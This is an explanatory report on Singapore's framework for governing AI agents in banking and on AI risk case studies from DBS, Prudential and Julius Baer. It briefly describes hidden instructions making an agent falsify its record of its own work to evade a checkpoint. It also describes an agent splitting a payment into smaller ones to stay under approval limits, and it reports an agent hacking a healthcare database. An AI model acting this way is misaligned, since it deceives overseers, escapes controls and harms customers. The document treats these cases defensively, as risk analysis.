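| Auto-execute | The payment goes through | S$2,000 to a regular supplier |
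| Observe | The payment goes through, with a flag for monitoring | S$2,000 to the same supplier, but a week earlier than usual |
| Escalate | The payment waits for a person's decision | The first payment to a new supplier |
| Deny | The system blocks the payment | Any payment to an account the company has barred |

According to Boksic, the engine weighs five factors: whether anyone can reverse the action, how much money it involves, how badly it could affect a customer, how sensitive it is under regulation, and how unusual it is. A limit based on money alone would miss some serious actions, such as sending a stranger an email that reveals a client's wealth, which involves no money but which the bank cannot undo.

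Some of the rules have a clear answer, such as whether a payment exceeds S$10,000. Rules specific to AI, such as whether the evidence is good enough, may produce only a probability. The firm then has to decide how low that probability can go before a person must review the case.

Firms can install the checkpoint in two ways. With native integration, the agent produces the record before each action. With a gateway, separate software intercepts the requests the agent sends to other systems. Fintech News Singapore notes that the gateway works with existing agents. A gateway may suit a bank that bought its agent from a supplier and cannot change it, but it may capture only the request, not the agent's reasons.

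The log records the envelope, the agent's authority, the rules applied, the outcome and the time each stage took. An auditor can then see why the system allowed a payment, as well as who received the money.

### The uses firms tried

The paper includes examples from Mastercard, Ant International, Visa, Circle, Manulife, and OCBC with Bank of Singapore. They cover corporate banking, wealth management and insurance (Lim, 2026, *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents*).

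MAS's announcement groups the uses of AI agents into three types. In payments and treasury work (managing a company's cash), agents carry out routine transactions within preset limits. In wealth management, they review documents and write structured assessments to help with compliance. In client engagement, they produce insights about clients and draft material for staff to use.

These examples suggest that SAFR can fit several kinds of work. The public summaries do not give error rates or say how many actions the checks blocked or wrongly allowed. A bank considering SAFR should ask the participating firms for those figures, because a framework that is easy to install can still miss many mistakes.

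### An agent that prepares a wealth review

Private banks have to understand how their clients became rich, partly to avoid handling the proceeds of crime. Bank of Singapore uses an agent called SOWA to write reports on the source of clients' wealth. Ruth Yeo, a relationship manager at the bank, said she used to spend days searching emails and documents, but now checks the details and refines SOWA's draft. This keeps a person who knows the client involved.

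In an invented example, another private bank wants an agent to prepare each client's annual investment review. The agent will collect the client's holdings, calculate the returns, compare the portfolio with the limits the client has agreed to and draft a report. The bank might set the following limits on the agent.

| Action | May the agent do it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read this client's holdings and earlier reviews | Yes, alone | It needs them for the review and cannot change them |
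| Calculate returns and draft the report | Yes, alone | The relationship manager will read the draft |
| Use a new type of statement from another bank | Yes, with a flag for monitoring | Unfamiliar layouts cause more errors |
| Include a recommendation to buy or sell | Only with the relationship manager's approval | The advice has to suit the client |
| Change the client's recorded tolerance for risk | Only with approval, after the manager has spoken to the client | The change would affect all later advice |
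| Send the report to the client | Only with the manager's approval | The bank cannot recall it |
| Place a trade or move money | No | A review does not require it |
| Open another client's file | No | It could mix up or reveal private information |
| Change its own permissions | No | It could remove all the other limits |

The bank should enforce the last three rules through access rights as well as the checkpoint. An agent with no credentials for the trading system cannot place a trade, even if someone wrote a rule badly.

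The bank also needs to choose which actions require approval. Suppose a manager has 80 clients and each client's annual review produces three requests. That makes 240 a year, or about one every working day, which leaves time to consider each one. If the manager also had to approve 30 document searches per review, the total would be 2,640, or more than ten a day, and the manager would probably start approving them without reading them.

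Each request should have a deadline, and the manager should have a deputy. If the manager does not answer within two working days, the request could go to the deputy, but silence should never count as approval.

Even with these limits, the agent can make mistakes in work it is allowed to do. Suppose a client has S$3 million in shares and US$1.5 million in bonds, and has agreed to keep no more than 65% of the portfolio in shares. At an exchange rate of S$1.30 to the US dollar, the bonds are worth S$1.95 million, so shares make up about 61% of the portfolio. If the agent misreads the bonds' value as S$1.5 million, it will calculate that shares make up about 67% and recommend selling S$75,000 of them to get back to the limit.

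A permissions check would not catch this, because the right agent is drafting a report for the right client. The bank could add a rule that compares the agent's total with the bank's own record of the client's assets. The agent's total would be S$4.5 million and the bank's S$4.95 million, so the system would stop the draft. The relationship manager might also notice the error if the approval request shows the calculation with its currencies, rather than only "shares above limit".

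### How the checks can fail

The paper acknowledges a weakness in the governance envelope, according to Boksic. A sophisticated attacker could use hidden instructions to make an agent falsify, consistently, the account of its work that the checkpoint relies on. A firm can make this attack harder by comparing the agent's account with a separate record of the requests it sent. Treblle, which published the article, sells software that keeps such records, but the advice is sound whichever supplier a firm uses.

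A series of permitted actions can also add up to one the firm would have stopped. An agent that may send up to S$10,000 without approval could pay a S$45,000 bill in five payments of S$9,000. It might do so simply because it was trying to finish the job and found that smaller payments went through. The firm should therefore limit the daily total and the total to each recipient, as well as the size of each payment.

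Unusual actions are hard to recognise when an agent is new because the firm has no record of the agent's normal behaviour. During the first weeks, the firm could send more actions to a person for approval and use the person's decisions to work out what is normal. It can later relax the limits for actions that people almost always approved, after checking that the approvals were right.

### When the customer owns the agent

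The agents discussed so far belong to the firm, which can register them and restrict their access. Customers can also use their own agents. For example, a customer might give a general-purpose assistant their bank password and ask it to pay the monthly bills.

In his speech *Advancing the Future of Finance* (2026), given at the Singapore FinTech Festival on 19 November 2026, Chia warned consumers against giving AI agents their login credentials. AsiaOne's *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details* (2026) reports that he said there were too few safeguards to keep the agents within their instructions. A password usually lets an agent do almost anything the customer could, and the bank may be unable to tell which of them is giving the instructions.

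Chia also asked who would bear responsibility if an agent made a wrong transaction or exceeded its instructions. If a customer asks an agent to pay a S$300 electricity bill and it pays S$3,000, the customer might blame the bank, the bank might blame the customer for sharing the password, and both might blame the agent's developer. Many financial institutions have not yet set terms for agents or given them a separate means of access.

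For the next phase of SAFR, MAS plans a common "know your agent" protocol through which a customer's agent and a financial institution would exchange information. The institution would learn which agent it is dealing with, whom the agent represents, what it has permission to do, where it came from and how reliable it is. The institution could then give the agent its own secure channel and decide what to allow. In the electricity example, the bank could let the agent pay that one company up to S$400 a month and refuse the S$3,000 payment.

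The protocol would give the bank evidence of what the customer authorised, which would help settle a dispute about who should pay. It would not show whether the customer's instructions were sensible.

### The Future of Finance Institute

In June 2026, MAS announced the Future of Finance Institute, which aims to speed up the adoption of new financial technologies. The institute has since begun work, starting with AI, according to MAS's *Future of Finance Institute Commences Operations, Starting with AI in Finance* (2026). It will help firms try SAFR through industry pilots and a sandbox, a controlled setting for experiments.

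MAS is also setting up a sandbox with the Institute for agents that use programmable money, meaning digital money that software can move when certain conditions are met. AsiaOne describes two uses. In the first, corporate treasury management, an agent could watch a company's cash and upcoming bills, then decide when to move funds between accounts. It would use tokenised deposits, which are bank deposits in the form of digital tokens. The company would set the agent's mandate, and the bank would set its own controls and decide on what terms to accept each instruction.

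The second use is payments. A customer's agent could pay with tokenised deposits or with stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep a steady value. The bank or payment company would check the agent's identity and authority before carrying out the instruction.

This work has become part of national policy. Gan (2026), in *Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong*, named safe agentic transactions as one of three National AI Missions for financial services, alongside preventing financial crime and financing small and medium-sized businesses. The Institute therefore has reason to show that agents are useful as well as to find out where they fail. Publishing the pilots that went badly along with the successful ones would help other firms judge the risks.

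### The taskforce on AI-driven attacks

On 28 July 2026, MAS and the Association of Banks in Singapore (ABS) announced the AI-Driven Cyber and Technology Risk Taskforce in response to the ability of the most advanced AI models to find software weaknesses quickly and automate attacks (MAS and ABS, 2026). The taskforce had been meeting since May. Its members are MAS, ABS, DBS, OCBC, UOB, the Singapore Exchange and two payment and banking infrastructure providers, NETS and Banking Computer Services.

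The taskforce will run trials of AI tools for cyber defence, develop guidance on how to detect, prevent and respond to AI-enabled attacks, and help firms share their experience of using AI in cybersecurity.

Its subject differs from SAFR's, but a bank has to deal with both. An attacker who cannot break into the payment system may try to take over an agent that already has access to it. The bank's security staff should therefore know which agents can move money and be able to withdraw their access quickly. The published list of members includes no insurers or asset managers, so these firms will depend on the taskforce to share its guidance.

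### Whether the existing guidelines are enough

MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance on agents would be useful, and it may or may not issue any.

In October, Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told Parliament that agents create new dimensions of risk but that existing guidelines and regulations apply to them (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; safeguards under review*). He pointed to human accountability, adequate controls and the duty to report incidents. He also said the government was reviewing how to strengthen its frameworks for more autonomous systems. The government was also testing agents itself, according to CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026).

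Members of Parliament had raised the subject after an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian national healthcare database. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, said no Singapore agency had reported an attack on its systems by an unsupervised agent. But agents are spreading and becoming more capable, so the lack of reports so far gives little indication of whether such attacks will happen in the next year.

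General principles have a practical advantage because detailed rules can go out of date quickly. Nikhil Rathi, who heads Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, said in June that legislation "will never keep up" with AI, PYMNTS reports. A rule written for agents that pay bills might not be suitable a year later if agents have started negotiating with one another.

Ravi Menon, a former head of MAS, said in November that AI agents act so quickly and independently that current financial safeguards may not contain the risks (Tan, 2026, *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon*). He wanted banks and wealth managers to set strict limits on agents. He said a family office that hires an outside manager does not approve every trade, and asked why an agent should have looser boundaries than an experienced portfolio manager.

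There is a good case for setting tighter limits on an agent than on a human portfolio manager. A manager who ignores a client's instructions can lose their job and reputation, and their mistakes usually affect only one group of clients. A bank might run the same agent for all its clients, so one fault could affect thousands of portfolios at once.

In May, the opposition politician Sylvia Lim asked what would lead Singapore to turn its voluntary national framework for AI agents into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors (Ministry of Digital Development and Information [MDDI], 2026). In a separate reply, MDDI said that firms' controls should match a system's risks and level of autonomy. In November, the government was still developing safeguards and standards with industry and other countries, according to AsiaOne's *'Who answers for AI agents?' Singapore working on safeguards as adoption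 grows* (2026).

Under the Guidelines, a firm is already accountable for its own agents and expected to control their risks. The main thing it lacks is a tested way to stop a bad action in time, and new rules alone would not provide one. The SAFR pilots may be more useful, provided the firms report how often the checks work.

The case for new guidance is stronger for customers' agents. The Guidelines deal with AI that financial institutions use, but a customer's agent may have no connection with the bank except the customer's password. The 2027 consultation would be a good time for MAS to address Chia's question about who bears the loss, ideally before many customers have given agents their passwords.

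## How DBS, Julius Baer, Prudential and an investment firm did it

The toolkit's third document contains case studies by four firms, written before MAS issued the final Guidelines in October 2026. According to MAS's release, carried by Mondo Visione, the case studies cover the firms' experiences, challenges and lessons learned.

DBS has published far more about its arrangements than the other firms. *MAS launches AI risk toolkit for financial institutions with case studies* (Yeo, 2026) describes only DBS's case in detail. The account of Prudential and Julius Baer below therefore relies on what those firms and their business partners have published outside the toolkit.

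### DBS's three questions and the PURE test

DBS began experimenting with AI in 2014 by piloting IBM's Watson system in wealth management. The bank's chief information officer, Eugene Huang, said in Frontier Enterprise's *DBS's approach to AI at scale* that these early efforts showed that any AI work would depend on data. DBS spent several years rebuilding its data systems, and its main rules for AI are still part of a framework for using data.

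DBS's *Responsible and Ethical AI in Banking and Finance* (2025) sets out the Responsible Data Use framework as three questions. "Can we use it?" covers privacy, security, access and data quality. "Should we use it?" is an ethical test called PURE, which stands for purposeful, unsurprising, respectful and explainable. "How do we use it?" covers the controls on the model, including a materiality rating, an entry in a registry, and named people responsible for the model.

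The second question matters because the law may allow a bank to do things that its customers would resent. Suppose a bank wants to offer health insurance to customers whose card payments suggest a recent illness. This example and the judgements in the last column are invented.

| Test | What DBS requires | How the insurance idea does |
|---|---|---|
| Purposeful | A clear and justifiable purpose | Passes if the bank can say how customers benefit |
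| Unsurprising | A use that customers would reasonably expect | Fails, because customers expect the bank to process a hospital payment and nothing more |
| Respectful | Respect for social norms, privacy and dignity | Probably fails, because the offer could reveal an illness to a relative who sees it |
| Explainable | A use and a reason that the bank can explain | Passes on paper, though few managers would want to give the explanation |

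The Singapore Economic Development Board's article *How DBS, Southeast Asia’s largest bank, is capturing the full value* makes clear that DBS judges surprise from the customer's point of view. Bank employees may be poor judges of this because they handle such data every day and little of it surprises them. A bank could describe an idea to 50 customers and ask what they think.

PURE tests how a bank uses data, while the third question covers the quality of the model. So a model could pass all four parts of PURE and still give wrong answers for one in three customers.

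DBS has used PURE since 2019, though EDB dates the framework to 2018. The Edge Singapore describes PURE as the bank's way of following MAS's FEAT principles.

### Who decides at DBS

According to DBS's *Singapore Fintech Festival 2025* (2025), a Group Responsible Data Use Committee oversees the arrangement. The data management team in the Chief Data Office owns PURE and the AI governance framework. A Responsible AI Taskforce, with members from several functions, looks for extra controls that generative AI may need as the bank uses it more widely. DBS requires more senior approval for generative AI than for its other AI.

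DBS's operations division has its own committee to review uses of AI. WatersTechnology's *Asia Awards 2025* (2025), which gave this arrangement a prize, reports that the committee reviewed 18 uses between May and December 2024 and that DBS rolled them out successfully. Celent's *DBS’s Responsible AI and Data Use Framework* (2025) mentions more than 20 uses of generative AI that DBS "reviewed and passed", and neither source mentions any that were rejected.

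A run of 18 approvals is weak evidence either way. A committee that rejects 15% of proposals would still approve 18 in a row about one time in 20, and DBS may have counted only the projects that went ahead.

The difficulties DBS describes mostly concern adoption. Employees needed to learn about data and AI, so the bank wrote seven training modules for beginners and nine for practitioners. Older systems were hard to connect to AI, so DBS used a central platform and reusable components. The third difficulty, the additional risks of new technology, is closest to the toolkit's subject. To manage these risks, DBS limited generative AI to internal uses at first, with close human oversight.

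DBS's chief executive, Tan Su Shan, said the bank's internal assistant, DBS-GPT, was "not so good" when it first came out, according to Fintech News Singapore.

### The model repository and CodeBuddy

The central repository that Yeo describes lets DBS monitor its AI models throughout their life. It is probably the system the bank calls ALAN, which Huang described as its "AI protocol and knowledge repository". DBS also uses ALAN to avoid repeating work. In an example from The Edge Singapore, a team trying to stop mortgage customers from leaving can look up how colleagues elsewhere dealt with the same problem, including the types of data and techniques they used, the final model and its accuracy.

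This second use should help keep the records current. Developers have little reason to maintain a register that only auditors read, but they will notice and complain if a record they want to reuse is wrong. Reuse can also spread mistakes. If one team miscalculates customers' incomes and 12 others copy its method, the bank has 13 faulty models, and the repository helps find them only if it records which teams copied the method.

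Yeo's example from the case study is CodeBuddy, a generative AI assistant that DBS built to help its developers write software. DBS introduced it in phases, with human oversight and strict data controls. Data controls for a coding assistant need to keep passwords and customer records out of developers' prompts.

The term "in-house" may apply only to the assistant, not the model behind it. Huang said DBS offers its applications several language models through an internal marketplace and can easily swap one for another. If CodeBuddy works this way, the bank would need to retest it after each swap, as with a chatbot whose supplier replaces the model.

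The Association of Banks in Singapore's guardrails handbook, to which DBS contributed, also recommends stricter controls for riskier coding. Yeo does not say whether CodeBuddy's controls vary in this way. They may also have to change over time, because DBS expects its AI tools to develop from "copilot" to "autopilot", according to Computer Weekly's *DBS rewires operating models for AI reasoning era*. A developer would struggle to check 5,000 lines from an agent as carefully as 20 lines suggested by an assistant.

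DBS took the same gradual approach across the bank. It started with generative tools for employees in 2023. In 2024 it added generative AI to Joy, a chatbot for corporate customers, which became its first generative system that customers used directly.

### DBS's published figures

The figures for 2025 come from the *CIO statement* in DBS's annual report. The figures for earlier years come from EDB and from *DBS Bank’s Billion-Dollar AI Dream — Realized*, an article by the research firm Forrester.

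| Year | Uses of AI | AI models | Value DBS attributes to AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Not given | Not given | S$370 million | Forrester |
| 2024 | Over 370 | 1,500 | S$750 million | EDB |
| 2025 | Over 430 | Over 2,000 | About S$1 billion | DBS |

The table's figure for the number of models is uncertain. Celent also reports over 370 uses, but only "over 800" models. The two model counts may come from different months, or DBS may have changed what it counts as a model.

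DBS also says it deploys AI much faster than before, but its starting point varies between sources.

| Source | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|
| Celent, 2025 | 18 months on average, for generative AI projects | 2 to 3 months |
| Huang, in Frontier Enterprise | 18 months, for AI and machine learning | About 2 to 3 months |
| DBS, October 2025 | 15 months | Under 3 months |
| Computer Weekly's *How DBS is industrialising AI across its business* | 12 to 15 months | 2 to 3 months |
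| DBS's annual report for 2025 | Not given | 7 to 10 weeks |

The time fell by between 75% and 89%, depending on the figures used. Huang's description of the 18 months is more plausible than Celent's, because DBS deployed its first generative systems in 2023 and so had little time to build up an 18-month average for that technology alone.

Huang credits the improvement to the bank's technology, including a set of already approved designs. A team using one of these does not have to work out its security from the beginning, so good controls can save time. But faster projects also put pressure on reviewers. A four-week risk review takes up about 5% of an 18-month project and 40% of a ten-week one, so a project manager who once barely noticed the review will now want to shorten it.

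### How DBS measures the value, and whether it covers risk

According to FCC Singapore, DBS told the Business Times that it calculated the S$1 billion by comparing a control group with customers it had offered AI-driven services. Suppose a bank offers an AI savings adviser to 100,000 customers and withholds it from 10,000 similar ones. If the first group brings in an average of S$52 each and the second S$50, the bank attributes S$2 per customer, or S$200,000 in total, to the adviser.

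This method is better than asking managers to estimate the benefit. It works best if the bank assigns customers to the groups at random and counts everyone who received the offer rather than only those who accepted it, who may have been keener savers anyway. The result can still be imprecise. If revenue per customer has a standard deviation of S$100, the true gain in this example could be anywhere from about zero to S$400,000.

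Forrester divides the value into extra revenue, cost savings and avoided risk, but DBS's published total does not separate them. It is also unclear from the public accounts whether DBS subtracts what it spent on AI. Comparing groups of customers would not work for CodeBuddy, which has no customers, though DBS could compare teams of developers. Tan Su Shan said the bank might keep using such comparisons for generative AI, but expected more of the benefit to come from the extra work its staff could take on.

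A few of DBS's figures concern risk. The bank says its fraud system flags high-risk transactions in under ten milliseconds and has saved 15% of customers' money from scams. Forrester's earlier article *DBS Bank's Billion-Dollar AI Dream* reports that AI helped the bank predict 95% of at-risk loans to small businesses. This recall figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many sound loans the system also flagged.

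These figures are all about AI reducing other risks, such as fraud and bad debt. The toolkit deals with harm that AI itself causes, and DBS has published no comparable figure for that. Tan told Global Finance that the bank's AI had brought "stronger risk management" and "improved controls", but gave no number for either.

Some of the S$1 billion could come from harming customers. If an AI adviser persuades customers to buy insurance they do not need, the bank earns more from them than from the control group and records the difference as value. Forrester says DBS also tracks whether customers save more and reduce their debts. Those results would better show whether the AI is good for customers.

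### Prudential's register and renewals

Prudential opened an AI Lab in Singapore in 2024, and employees proposed more than 100 uses for AI after its soft launch that August, according to the insurer. Some of these proposals may never have become working systems.

Prudential Singapore's *Sustainability Brief 2025* (2025) states that the company evaluates all its AI, whether built in-house or bought, against eight ethics principles. Applying the same principles to both is sensible because a wrong answer from either can harm a policyholder.

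Prudential advertised for an *AI Governance Manager* who would maintain a register of AI systems and oversee each one through registration, risk assessment, approval, monitoring and recertification. The manager would report to the head of enterprise data governance and work with a group-wide team, which is one way to connect a local business with its parent company's rules.

Recertification means someone has to renew an approval. Suppose an insurer approves a claims chatbot for 12 months. If the chatbot's owner leaves and nobody replaces them, the approval runs out and the governance manager has to ask who is responsible. But people may renew approvals without looking at the system, so the insurer should ask for something new each time, such as the latest test results.

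Another Prudential job advertisement lists the MindForge handbook among the frameworks that applicants should know. This is a small sign that a firm uses the toolkit in its daily work, although Prudential helped write the handbook. A job advertisement describes what a company wants an employee to do, so it doesn't show how well the process works.

### Julius Baer's move from principles to controls

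Julius Baer, a Swiss private bank, gave its risk department a leading role. LatticeFlow AI's *Setting Up AI Risk Management* introduces a video in which Angela Carpintieri, who heads analytics and transformation under the chief risk officer, explains how the bank turned high-level AI principles into detailed risk controls. LatticeFlow AI sells AI governance technology and presents the bank as a success story, so it has little reason to discuss any problems.

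Turning a principle into a test is like turning a risk appetite into a limit. For an assistant that answers bankers' questions about investment products (an example that is not Julius Baer's), the principle that AI should be reliable could become a quarterly test of 200 questions with known answers. The assistant would pass if it got no more than four wrong. A reviewer should also ask what the test leaves out, such as questions in other languages.

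In the Swiss Bankers Association's *Erfolgreiche GenAI-Implementierung ist kein Sprint, sondern ein strategischer Transformationsprozess* (roughly, "successful generative AI implementation is a strategic transformation, not a sprint"), the interviewee was asked about daily work at a bank like Julius Baer and stressed governance, risk management and a method with clearly defined phases. The phased method resembles DBS's gradual approach.

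Which department leads probably affects what a firm notices. A data office, as at DBS, knows where the information came from and who may use it. A risk office is more used to challenging business managers, but may hear about a project later. Whichever leads, the other needs a say before launch.

### The unnamed firm, and what a small firm could copy

The fourth case comes from an investment firm that Yeo does not name, so readers cannot check it against the firm's annual reports, regulatory history or press coverage. Anonymity may also have made the firm more candid, since a firm can admit to a failed project more easily if its clients will not recognise it. This makes the case a good place to look for difficulties that the other three firms would rather not disclose.

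In the table, "not reported" means that neither press coverage of the toolkit nor the firm's other publications cover the point.

| Firm | Who approves | How it rates risk | What it records | What a small firm could copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBS | Responsible data use committees, with more senior approval for generative AI | Materiality of each use | Data types, techniques, final model and accuracy | Ask the four PURE questions before using client data in a new way |
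| Prudential | Not reported, though a governance manager oversees approvals | Risk assessment after registration, and a check against eight principles | Register of AI systems | Give every approval an end date |
| Julius Baer | Not reported | Controls that the risk department derived from AI principles | Not reported | Turn each principle into a test that a system can fail |
| Investment firm | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Nothing specific |

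The suggestions for small firms are inferences from the larger firms' practices. An adviser with eight employees could put the PURE questions and an end date on the same page as its short AI policy.

### What consortium members say they gained

QA Financial's *MAS sets global AI testing benchmark* collects comments from several firms that worked on the toolkit. The most specific comes from Marko Milek of BlackRock, the asset manager, who said the firm already had strong foundations in information security, third-party risk and model management, and had added to them for AI. In his view, the framework helps firms catalogue their AI, connect vendor risk with their wider risk management, and manage the risk of each use as they grow.

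Milek's account fits what MAS found at banks in 2024, when most had extended their existing arrangements. It also makes it hard to tell how much the toolkit contributed, since a firm with BlackRock's resources might have done much of this without it.

Other members' comments were more general. Frankie Phua of UOB said effective governance gives firms the "confidence to innovate at pace". Ravindaran Nair of Prudential called the toolkit a benchmark for markets across the region, and Andreas Zingg of Julius Baer stressed the value of an internationally aligned framework. David Tan of Income Insurance said firms of different sizes could apply the guidance proportionately. That is encouraging, but Income is a large insurer, and a small broker's view would be better evidence.

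These people were praising work their own firms had helped produce. Sam Burrett, a director at MinterEllison, a law firm outside the consortium, praised the handbook's steps for extending existing governance without duplication and its decision flows for assessing individual uses. He said most organisations his firm works with have an AI policy but "very few have actually operationalised AI governance". His praise suggests that the handbook meets a need, although his firm advises on AI governance and also benefits when clients feel that need.

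None of them gave a figure from before and after their firm adopted the practices.

### What evidence would show less harm

The four firms chose and wrote their own cases, and a firm that had just suffered a serious AI failure would be unlikely to volunteer. Neither Yeo's account of the DBS case nor DBS's own descriptions of its framework mentions any incidents, rejected projects or costs. These details are worth looking for first in the other three cases, because they would show whether the controls ever stopped anything and what each firm paid for them.

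To show that the practices reduce harm, firms would need to publish data such as:

- serious AI incidents per 100 systems each year, by risk rating
- the share of those incidents that staff found before a customer complained
- proposals that reviewers rejected, or approved only after changes
- compensation paid to customers for AI errors
- the hours that staff spent on reviews and monitoring

The number of incidents can mislead at first, because a firm that starts looking for AI errors will find more of them. Its count may rise while its customers become safer. Compensation and upheld complaints depend less on how hard the firm looks.

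Operational losses, which banks suffer through failed systems, human error and fraud, would be another useful measure. The Federal Reserve Bank of Boston published a paper in September 2025 on AI and operational losses at US bank holding companies. MAS could support a similar study in Singapore.

Firms also need something to compare their results with. DBS's operations division started its review committee in Singapore and later extended it to China, Hong Kong, India, Indonesia and Taiwan. In the months between, the bank could have compared incidents in Singapore with those in markets that did not yet have the committee, allowing for differences such as riskier systems in one market.

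Even DBS probably has too few AI systems to show by itself whether the controls reduce serious incidents. Suppose 10% of AI systems have a serious incident each year and the controls halve that to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a study would need about 435 systems with the controls and 435 without them. DBS has just over 430 uses of AI in total. The 24 financial firms in the consortium could reach that number together if they agreed on what counts as a serious incident and reported their results to MAS in the same form.
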